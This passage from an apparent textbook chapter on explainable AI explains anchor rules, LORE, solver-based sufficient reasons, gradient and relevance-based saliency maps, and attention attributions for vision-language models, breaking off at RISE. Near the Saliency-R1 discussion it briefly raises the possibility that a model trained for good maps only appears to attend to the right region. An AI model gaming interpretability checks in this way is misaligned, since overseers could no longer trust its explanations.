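| free | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
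| prize | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| free, click | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| free, prize | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| free, prize, click | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |

The anchor is {free, prize}. Adding "click" would halve the coverage and gain nothing.

Real inputs have too many features for a full table, so the method samples variations of the input. For text, it keeps the words in the rule and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. For tabular data, it keeps the values in the rule and copies the rest of the row from another record. For an image, it divides the picture into patches, keeps those in the rule and pastes another picture over the rest.

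The number of possible rules doubles with every feature, so the method cannot test them all either. It starts with an empty rule and tries adding each feature in turn. To find the most precise candidate with few runs of the model, it repeatedly samples for two rules, the one with the highest estimated precision and whichever other rule has the highest plausible precision. It stops sampling when the second rule's highest plausible precision is no more than a small tolerance above the first rule's lowest. It keeps extending the selected rule in this way, one feature at a time, until a rule passes the precision threshold with high confidence.

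This simple version looks for the shortest rule, as did a forerunner, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016). A poor early choice can make it miss a better rule, so in their experiments Ribeiro and colleagues kept the ten best candidates at each length and returned the passing rule with the highest coverage. Each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing and adapting rules found for earlier inputs.

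Anchors work poorly near a model's decision boundary, where almost any change flips the decision. In one example, a model estimated a 57% chance that a man earned more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor needed nine of his twelve recorded features. A reader can infer from such a rule that the case was close, but the rule applies to hardly anyone else. Even ordinary anchors can be narrow. For a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, the average anchor covered 1.1% of new cases.

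### What readers could predict

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict a model's behaviour. They recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course, and compared anchors with LIME, which gives each feature a weight. In two of the four tasks, the models predicted income and rearrest. Participants saw ten predictions without explanations, then guessed the model's decision on ten new cases. They did the same again after seeing one explanation, and again after a second. In the other two tasks, they predicted a model's answers to 20 questions about an image, before and after seeing explanations. Each participant used anchors for one task of each kind and LIME for the other, and could always answer "I don't know".

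The table shows how often participants were right when they did make a prediction.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME | One anchor | Two LIME | Two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.9% | 87.4% |
| Rearrest | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 72.9% | 95.8% |
| First image | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | – | – |
| Second image | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | – | – |

Anchors did much better in four of the six comparisons and slightly worse in the other two. They were also quicker to use. An income prediction took 13 seconds with one anchor and 28.5 seconds with one LIME explanation. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

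The high percentages exclude the cases that participants declined to predict. With one anchor, they made a prediction for only 43% of the income cases, compared with 89% with one LIME explanation and 80% with none. Of all cases, they therefore predicted roughly 43% correctly with an anchor, 61% with LIME and 44% with no explanation. They got about 0%, 28% and 36% wrong. The anchor stopped participants from guessing where they had no basis for a prediction, but it did not help them predict more cases correctly than they did with no explanation. Avoiding such guesses is valuable if a wrong prediction could do serious harm, though the figures for each explanation come from only about half of a small group.

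### LORE: a small tree around one input

An anchor gives conditions that keep a decision in place, but someone a bank has refused may care more about what would change the decision. LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), provides both. It is based on the idea that a model's decision boundary may be very complicated overall but is probably simple near any one input.

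LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate neighbours of the input, then fits a small decision tree to the model's decisions on them. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the set of neighbours as balanced, so that the tree has enough examples of each decision to find the boundary between them. The path the original input follows through the tree is the rule, and nearby paths that end in a different decision show which changes to the input would change the model's decision.

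For the spam message with all three words, the tree would test "free" and then "prize", giving the rule "if free and prize, then flag". Removing either word would reverse the tree's decision. However, the rule and the suggested changes describe the tree, which may differ from the model even close to the input, so it is worth running the model on a suggested change before acting on it.

### Sufficient reasons: rules without exceptions

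A sufficient reason is stricter than a rule with a precision of 0.95, because it allows no exceptions. It is a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take, and dropping any value from the set would lose that guarantee. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, called this a prime-implicant explanation, after a term from logic, and described anchors as its probabilistic extension. It is also called an abductive explanation. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) distinguishes a prime implicant, which is a property of the classifier as a whole, from an abductive explanation, which must also be true of the input at hand.

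Shih and colleagues converted each classifier into a diagram that gives the same decision on every input, and computed the reasons from the diagram. The conversion can take exponentially long. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, avoided this conversion by using a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a list of constraints or proves that none exist. They wrote a neural network as linear equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each hidden unit to record whether it was active. Their procedure starts with every input value fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, the solver searches for values of the free inputs that would change the decision. If it finds any, the procedure fixes that input again; otherwise the input stays free.

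Take a message that contains only "click", which the spam filter does not flag:

1. Free the value of "free". With "prize" still absent, the score is at most 1, so the decision cannot change. "Free" stays free to vary.
2. Free "prize" as well. The solver finds a message with both words, which the filter would flag, so "prize" has to be fixed as absent again.
3. Free "click". Without "prize", the score still cannot reach 2, so "click" can vary too.

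The result is the reason {no "prize"}. The procedure runs the solver once per input and returns a minimal set, meaning that every value in it is needed. A different set might still have fewer values, but finding the smallest can take exponentially many runs. On 3 of 12 small datasets, Ignatiev and colleagues could not find the smallest reasons for all the examples within half an hour. Where they could, the smallest reasons were only slightly shorter. In a breast cancer dataset with nine features, the average length fell from 5.15 values to 4.86.

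### More than one correct explanation

If the procedure had started with "prize" instead of "free", it would have returned {no "free"}. Both reasons are correct and minimal, each with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/2. Either absence can be freed alone, but not both, so a solver cannot test each input separately and then free all that pass. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) identify this in *FAME* as the main obstacle to speeding up the procedure by freeing many inputs at once.

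Larger models can have many reasons for the same decision. Shih and colleagues built a small university admissions classifier with four yes-or-no features: work experience, a first application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. For an applicant with all four, it has three reasons to say yes:

- work experience and good grades;
- work experience, a first application and a passed exam;
- a first application, a passed exam and good grades.

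In another test, a classifier predicted the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes. Its prediction for one Republican had 30 different reasons, and the two shortest each involved nine votes.

The order in which the procedure frees the inputs determines which reason it finds. Ignatiev and colleagues showed this with small networks that told two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3. When they freed pixels row by row from the top left, the reason consisted of the lower part of the image. It was logically correct, but they conceded that it gave a person no reasonable hint of why the network had chosen that digit. When they freed the pixels far from the centre first, the reason included pixels closer to the middle, where the digit was. Similarly, when an applicant is rejected, whoever sets the order chooses which of several true explanations the applicant receives.

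### How large a network solvers can handle

The digit networks had 15 or 20 hidden units. An explanation took 53 seconds on average and kept 64% of the 784 pixels. Researchers have since explained larger networks mainly by weakening the guarantee. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, note that under the original definition the free inputs can take any value, while in the more feasible version they can move only a small distance from their original values.

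Faster solvers also calculate ranges instead of searching through every case. In a toy network from the same paper, the input is (0, 1, 1) and the two classes score 15 and 46. If the last two inputs stay fixed and the first varies between 0 and 1, a hidden unit that computes 2·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 must lie between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the network shows that the first class scores between 15 and 22 and the second between 46 and 55, so the second class always scores higher. In a deep network, the ranges can become so wide that they overlap even when the decision would not change, which leaves the result inconclusive. Bassan and colleagues first merged units that behave alike, which gave a smaller network whose reasons are provably valid for the original. They also found that most explanations from methods without guarantees were not sufficient.

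FAME uses ranges to free many pixels at once. On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, an earlier method took 185 seconds per image and kept 338 features, while FAME took 7.4 seconds and kept 322. On a simpler traffic-sign network, FAME was also much faster but kept slightly more features. Boumazouza and colleagues also explained decisions of a compact residual network, a deeper design, on colour photographs. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) also tested residual networks, but on handwritten digits.

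*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) explains decisions by the largest of these networks, which has 17 million parameters and about 230,000 ReLUs, simple units that output 0 for any negative input. The paper reports that provably minimal reasons had previously been possible only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. On average, over three images of each kind, explaining a handwritten digit took about 74 minutes and a colour photograph 109 minutes. The network came from research on training models to resist small changes to their inputs, and no pixel of a digit could change by more than a quarter of the brightness range.

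Even then, the digit explanations kept 457 of the 784 pixels on average. For 207 of these, the solver found an altered image that changed the decision. It ran out of time on the other 249, so some of them may be unnecessary. The small language model that J-Miner explained has about 800 million parameters, nearly 50 times as many as this network.

### Which inputs the rule has to cover

Anchors avoid most of this computation by sampling altered inputs, but the resulting rule then depends on where those inputs come from. In the mailbox of 1,000 messages from the previous section, "prize" never appeared without "free". If the altered inputs come from that mailbox, the rule {prize} has a precision of 1, although the filter would not flag a message with "prize" alone. The filter also flags so few of those messages that a rule with no conditions passes the usual threshold for any message it does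 not flag, and the explanation then contains no words from the message.

The way a program alters texts also affects the rules it finds. *A Sea of Words* (2022) proves that Anchors gives sensible results for simple if-then classifiers, but can omit a word that occurs too many times in the text. If the program replaces each word with probability one half, a word that occurs five times disappears completely from only 1 altered text in 32. A rule can therefore reach a precision of about 97% without that word, even if the decision depends on it.

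Image anchors have the opposite problem, because pasting one picture over another produces unrealistic scenes. Ribeiro and colleagues called their examples bizarre, but the examples showed that a network could still classify a picture as a beagle when the dog had no legs or was under water. *GANchors* (2019) proposes filling in the rest of the image with a generative model, to stay closer to the classifier's training images.

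A solver is the most extreme case, because a single strange input is enough to make it add another value to the reason. Some reasons keep over half of an image partly because many pixels are needed only to exclude patterns that nobody would write or photograph. Limiting the changes to a small distance removes some of these patterns, but the guarantee then covers only images nearly identical to the original.

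Whether the longer reason is worth having depends on who chooses the inputs. In the mailbox, {free, prize} needs "free" only because of messages that nobody has sent. If the senders are ordinary customers, the shorter rule {prize} is never wrong. But a spammer could send messages that contain "prize" without "free", and the filter would let them through.

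## Saliency maps computed from gradients

A rule that explains an image classification may list hundreds of pixels without ranking them. A saliency map shows which pixels matter most. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, is the least computationally demanding way to obtain the map's attributions. It starts at the network's output and works back one layer at a time, multiplying rates of change. If it continues past the parameters to the input, a single backward pass gives the gradient of an output score with respect to every pixel.

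### The plain gradient

When a model's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights show how much each pixel matters. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended this idea to deep networks. Close to a given image x₀, a network's score S is approximately a weighted sum:

S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

The gradient w can therefore serve as the weights. A colour pixel has three gradients, one each for its red, green and blue values, and the map shows the largest absolute value among them.

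A bright pixel is one where a tiny change would move the score a lot, either up or down. The map does not show how much that pixel contributes to the image's current score. Even so, the bright areas often lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to enter an object-locating competition. Their network had been trained only on image labels, not object locations. With five guesses per image, the boxes they drew from the maps had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner, which used location data in training, had an error rate of 29.9%.

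The three-word spam filter has a gradient if its inputs are continuous, so that a word can be partly present. Its score is s = 2·x1·x2 + x3, where x1, x2 and x3 stand for "free", "prize" and "click", and its gradient is (2·x2, 2·x1, 1). The gradient is (2, 2, 1) for a message with all three words and (0, 0, 1) for a message with only "click". In the second case, the values for "free" and "prize" are zero because adding a small amount of either word alone would not change the score, even though adding both words would get the message flagged.

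### Why the score and not the decision

A gradient map of the filter's decision would be blank for almost every input. The decision is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Differentiating the score avoids this problem, but the resulting map can include features that make no difference to the decision. For example, "click" has a gradient of 1 although it never changes whether the filter flags a message.

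Image classifiers offer a further choice, because they usually convert their class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax. A class can gain probability simply because the scores of other classes fall. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used the score before softmax when they generated images to represent a class. With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability P is

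∂P/∂x = P·(1 − P)·(∂S₁/∂x − ∂S₂/∂x)

At P = 0.99 the factor P·(1 − P) is about 0.01, so the gradient is tiny when the network is most certain. Because the factor is the same for all pixels, rescaling the map to fill the colour range removes it and leaves the difference between the two scores' gradients. A map of the probability therefore shows what separates one class from the other, unlike a map of the score, which concerns only one class.

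### Saturation and noise

The gradient can also vanish because the score itself has stopped rising, which is called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which suggests that x is irrelevant, yet the output would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, in an image classifier, a feature that provides more than enough evidence for a class may appear dark in the map.

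Gradient maps also look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that much of this grain comes from meaningless local fluctuations. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy that a person could not tell apart from it. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel changed sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map M for each copy and averages the results:

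SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and more than about 50 copies brought little visible improvement. The averaged map describes sensitivity around the image rather than at a single point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows that if the maps keep their signs, their average estimates the gradient of a slightly blurred version of the score. This no longer holds if the program drops the signs before averaging.

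Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare the maps with, so they judged 200 images by eye. Their evidence that SmoothGrad's maps are cleaner therefore supports plausibility more than faithfulness. Smoothing also does little about saturation. In the example above, adding a little noise to x = 2 keeps it on the flat part of the function, so the average gradient is still 0. The added noise can also push pixels outside the range of values that images can have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining grain to these impossible images and puts the proportion at up to 12.6%.

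The appearance of a map also depends on how a program draws it. A few pixels often have far higher gradients than the rest, and unless the program caps them, for example at the 99th percentile, the map may look almost entirely black. Dropping the signs of the gradients gave clearer maps for photographs. A ball may be darker than its background in one photograph and lighter in another, so whether brightening it raises the score depends on the scene. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, positive gradients were informative.

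### Gradient times input

To estimate contributions instead of sensitivities, a program can multiply each gradient by the value of the input:

attributionᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

In a weighted sum, the gradient for an input multiplied by the input's value is exactly what that input adds to the score. In other models, this product estimates how much the score would fall if the input were set to zero, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same as the input goes to zero.

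For the spam message with all three words, the attributions are again (2, 2, 1). Removing "free" or "prize" alone lowers the score by 2, but removing both also lowers it by only 2. The attributions therefore count the pair's effect twice and add up to 5, while the score is 3.

If black is encoded as 0, multiplying the gradient by the input always gives black pixels an attribution of 0, so the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Multiplication can also copy edges from the photograph into the map even if the gradient has none. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that multiplying by the input carries much of the image's structure into the map whatever the network's parameters are, and recommended comparing maps with and without this step.

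### Guided backpropagation

Another way to get a cleaner picture is to change the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation lets the gradient through a ReLU, a unit that outputs 0 for any negative input, only if the unit was active. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network, lets it through only if the gradient arriving from above is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, required both and called the method guided backpropagation:

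gradient passed down = gradient from above, if it is positive and the unit was active; otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation removes the influence of units that lower the score, and its maps show sharp outlines of eyes, fur and other details. But Springenberg and colleagues noted that the result is not a true gradient, and it can have the wrong sign. Suppose the score is max(0, x) − max(0, 2x). At x = 1, the first term has slope 1 and the second has slope 2, so the true gradient is 1 − 2 = −1. Guided backpropagation blocks the second term because it lowers the score, and returns +1.

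The sharp outlines are also nearly the same for different classes. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) found that the maps for "cat" and "dog" were almost identical for a photograph containing both animals. Such maps show visible details that activate the network, but reveal little about why one class scored higher than another. They also change little when researchers replace the network's parameters with random numbers.

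### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by adding up gradients along a path instead of using only the gradient at the image. The method needs a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves from there to the actual input x in a straight line. At a fraction α of the way, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). Call the score at that point g(α). Each input changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ along the line, so by the chain rule the score changes at the rate

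g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ

where the gradients are those at x′ + α(x − x′). Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the score, S(x) − S(x′). The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so the total divides into one term for each input. That term is the input's integrated gradient:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ dα

In words, it is the change in the input multiplied by the average gradient along the line. The derivation also proves the property called completeness, that the attributions sum to the change in score from the baseline input:

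Σᵢ IGᵢ = S(x) − S(x′)

The proof allows for the sharp corners that ReLUs create. For the saturating function, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in the input gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

The table shows the attributions for the spam message (1, 1, 1) with two baselines. In both cases they sum to 3, because both baselines have a score of 0.

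| Baseline | Point on the path | Gradient there | Average gradient | Change in input | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (α, α, α) | (2α, 2α, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (α, 1, α) | (2, 2α, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |

With the empty message as the baseline, "free" and "prize" share the 2 points they produce together. If the baseline already contains "prize", that word gets an attribution of 0, although the gradient with respect to it is 2 at the message itself. The attributions then explain why the message scores higher than one containing only "prize", and a word in both messages cannot account for that difference.

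Completeness alone does not determine how to divide the total among the inputs. A path that adds "free" first, then "prize", then "click" gives (0, 2, 1), which also sums to 3. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to inputs that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values. Averaging the attributions over every order of adding the inputs also has this property and gives Shapley values.

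The attributions also don't show how the inputs work together. A filter with the score x1 + x2 + x3 would also get (1, 1, 1) for this message. With the same threshold of 2, that filter would flag a message containing only "free" and "click", which the original filter lets through. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not address interactions between inputs.

Another difficulty is that the attributions depend on the scores of inputs along the path that may never occur, such as a message containing half of the word "free". The score 2·x1²·x2 + x3 agrees with the original on all eight possible messages, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. Its integrated gradients from the empty message are (4/3, 2/3, 1), so "free" now gets twice as much as "prize". For photographs, the path from a black image consists of darkened copies, and the network may behave erratically on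 these if its training images were all normally lit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes some variants that start from a blurred image and gradually sharpen it, and others that bend the path according to the gradients along it.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. For the spam filter and the empty baseline, this gives (1 + 1/m, 1 + 1/m, 1). One step reproduces gradient times input, (2, 2, 1), and 20 steps give (1.05, 1.05, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. Completeness provides a check on the number of steps, but not on the choice of baseline. If the attributions do not add up to the change in score, the number of steps is too low.

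### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the whole score. The baseline should also contain no signal of its own, which a low score doesn't guarantee. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" becomes zero, but using it as a baseline would introduce traces of the microscope and the alterations into the map. The researchers used a black image for object recognition and an all-zero input for text, which corresponds to no actual text.

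A pixel that equals the baseline always gets an attribution of 0. With a black baseline, as with gradient times input, a black object therefore cannot appear in the map, even if the network recognises it by its colour. A grey baseline hides grey pixels instead. Expected gradients addresses this by averaging the results over many baselines drawn from the training images. This takes more computation, and the image is then compared with typical images rather than a blank one.

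Despite these limits, integrated gradients can reveal faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied them to a network that predicted the activity of molecules and noticed that several atoms had identical attributions despite being bonded to different atoms. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds. In a network that graded eye disease from photographs of the retina, the edges of lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones, which suggested that the network relied on the boundaries. Integrated gradients were still the most widely used path method in 2026, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

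### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed dividing the score itself among the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts by giving the output unit a relevance equal to its score. Each unit then distributes its relevance among the units below in proportion to what each contributed to it. If unit i has activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢₖ to unit k, then

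Rᵢ = Σₖ Rₖ · (aᵢ·wᵢₖ) / (Σⱼ aⱼ·wⱼₖ)

The total stays the same from layer to layer. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares this to an electrical circuit, where all the current that enters a junction also leaves it. In the finished map, positive pixels count as evidence for the class and negative ones as evidence against it.

To apply LRP to the spam filter, write it as a small network with one hidden unit:

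h = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), s = 2·h + x3

For the message (1, 1, 1), h is 1 and the score is 3. The hidden unit receives a relevance of 2 and "click" receives 1. "Free" and "prize" contribute equally to h, so each gets 1, giving attributions of (1, 1, 1). This calculation ignores the constant −1. If the constant also takes a share, the contributions to h are 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1. "Free" and "prize" then get 2 each and the constant gets −2. The words' attributions become (2, 2, 1), the same as with gradient times input. This match is expected, because *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that basic LRP comes close to gradient times input in ReLU networks.

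The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two units contribute 1 and −0.99, the sum is 0.01, and their shares of the relevance are 100 and −99 times the amount they have to divide. Researchers therefore use modified rules:

- the ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator, which keeps the shares moderate but absorbs some of the relevance;
- the γ-rule increases the positive weights, so that evidence for the class counts for more;
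- the αβ-rule distributes relevance separately over positive and negative contributions, and with α = 1 and β = 0 it uses only the positive ones.

People often combine LRP rules for image networks. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested combinations with the ε-rule in the layers near the output and the α = 1, β = 0 rule in the rest. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes having to choose and tune the rules for each dataset as the main drawback. Bach and colleagues had defined LRP as a set of constraints rather than one algorithm, and pointed out that many divisions of the score satisfy them.

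Some rules can even assign relevance to an input that has no effect. Take the score max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x2), which equals x1 when neither input is negative. At x1 = x2 = 1, the basic rule correctly gives (1, 0). The rule that uses only positive contributions ignores the second term and divides the relevance of the first equally, giving (½, ½). If the network computed x1 directly, the same rule would give (1, 0).

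Sundararajan and colleagues objected to LRP on these grounds, arguing that two networks with the same output for every input should have the same attributions. Gradients meet this requirement. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the objection, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that LRP with standard rules meets the requirement in some types of network. Someone who wants to know how a particular network arrives at its score might accept attributions that depend on its internal structure, but the example shows that such attributions can also be wrong about the function the network computes.

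*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which runs the network on both the input and a baseline and records how much each unit's activation differs. It then divides the difference in score among the inputs in one backward pass. In the saturating function, the output differs by 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, so x gets an attribution of 1. DeepLIFT takes far less computation than integrated gradients, but it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

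Scientists still use LRP. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* applied the ε-rule to a network that modelled the Lorenz-63 system, a standard set of equations for chaotic behaviour. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), a study of biological networks, compared four rules on synthetic test graphs, keeping the model fixed so that differences between the explanations came from the rules.

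### Grad-CAM and its coarse maps

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues developed for convolutional networks, stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Each convolutional layer produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly a learned pattern is present at each position. In the last convolutional layer, the patterns may correspond to parts of objects, and the grid still preserves their rough location, which later layers usually lose.

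Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score S with respect to every cell of every feature map Aₖ in that layer. It averages the gradients over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per map, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

wₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

Bright regions show where the network detected patterns that, on average, raise the score for the chosen class. For the photograph of the cat and the dog, the map for each class highlights the matching animal. In a test of locating objects with one network and one guess per image, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps were wrong for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from plain gradients.

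The maps are coarse because the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the network in that test, has only 14 × 14 cells. The input is 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell stands for a block of 16 × 16 pixels. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph makes it look smooth but adds no detail. A cell's value also depends on pixels outside its block, so the highlighted area shows location only approximately. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by guided backpropagation to add fine detail such as a cat's stripes. In the combined map, the highlighted region depends on the class, but the detail inside it has the faults of guided backpropagation.

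Averaging the gradients loses further information. Suppose a feature map has four cells, all with an activation of 1, and gradients of 4, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 1, so Grad-CAM highlights all four cells equally, although only the first affects the score. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and gets 4, 0, 0 and 0.

This matters most for small objects. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani et al., 2026) replaces the average with the main spatial pattern in the gradients and combines layers with finer and coarser grids. On brain scans, where tumours fill only a few percent of the image, the brightest point of its maps fell on the tumour 71% more often than with HiResCAM, the best of the eight older methods tested. In everyday photographs, combining layers raised this rate by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the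 largest. These figures measure how well a map locates an object that a person has marked, so a faithful map of a network that relies on the surroundings could score badly.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a token. Their main layers have no convolutional feature maps and instead pass information between tokens through attention, using weights that determine how much each token takes from every other token. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* names two methods as standard for transformers, attention rollout and a version of LRP that propagates relevance through the attention layers.

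Attention rollout follows the attention weights from the last layer back to the patches. If A₁ to A_L are the tables of attention weights in the L layers, it multiplies

(A_L + I)/2 × … × (A₁ + I)/2

The identity matrix I represents the part of each token that passes through a layer unchanged. Rollout uses no gradients and no class score, so for an image containing a cat and a dog, it produces the same map for both classes. Gradient-weighted rollout corrects this by also using the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight.

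Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, used both forms to compare two vision transformers that identified bird species. One model first learned to classify the photographs and the other to caption them, before both were trained on classification. With both forms, the maps for the caption-trained model placed less weight on the background and more on annotated parts such as the beak and wings. Plain rollout was acceptable here because each photograph contained only one labelled bird. Both forms produced maps of 14 × 14 patches, so these transformer maps were no finer than the original Grad-CAM maps.

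Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, produce their answers one token at a time. Each token has its own score, so each could have its own saliency map. In the answer "a dog on a red sofa", "dog" and "sofa" should depend on different regions of the image, and "a" may hardly depend on the image at all. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP and rollout fit such answers poorly because researchers designed them for models with a single output.

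Their own method computes how much each image token adds directly to the score of the next word. A transformer builds its final state by adding the output of each layer, and the attention part of this sum can be split by token. The method keeps only positive contributions and reuses numbers the model has already computed, so it needs no gradients or extra passes. For a model that reasons in writing before it answers, the method multiplies the attention between the image and the reasoning by the attention between the reasoning and the answer. The resulting map shows which image tokens contributed to the answer through the written reasoning.

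Gong and colleagues compared methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model, by deleting the most salient pixels from an image or adding only those pixels to a blank one. They then measured how likely the model was to give its original caption, on a scale where the blank image scores 0 and the full image scores 100. With a good map, the score should be low after deletion and high after insertion.

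| Method | 30% of pixels deleted | 30% of pixels inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 78.3 | 28.0 |
| Attention rollout | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| LRP adapted to attention | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| Gong and colleagues | 50.3 | 45.2 |

Of these four methods, Grad-CAM did worst on both measures, though researchers still routinely compare new methods against it. The adapted LRP and the new method had similar scores, but the new method takes much less computation.

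Because the maps take little computation, Gong and colleagues could use them in training. They rewarded the model when more of the map's brightness fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the relevant parts of the image. This improved the model's performance but made the maps harder to interpret. The maps show only direct contributions to the answer, not information that reaches it by other routes inside the network. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work that found these indirect contributions to be minor, but that work did not study models trained to produce good maps. Such training could teach a model to use the right region, or only to move its direct contributions there while it still relies on something else.

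## Saliency maps computed by removing parts of the input

Computing a gradient requires access to the inside of a network, and the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the pixels. A more direct test of whether a region matters is to remove it, run the model again and compare the two scores. This works for any model that returns a score, even if its parameters are secret. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified 26 explanation methods based on this idea. They differ in how they remove part of the input, which model output they track, and how they combine the results into one number for each part.

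### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether their network recognised objects or relied on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. An occlusion map shows the drop in score:

attribution of a patch = S(image) − S(image with that patch covered)

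In a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A pattern can therefore activate a network strongly even when the decision depends mainly on something else.

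The size of the square affects the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels was a good compromise between sharp and smooth results. Occlusion also covers only one place at a time. If a photograph shows two dogs, covering either one may barely change the score for "dog", and the map then makes both look unimportant.

### RISE: averaging over random masks

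Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoided this limitation by covering many places at once. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a grid of 7 × 7 cells and keep each cell with probability ½.
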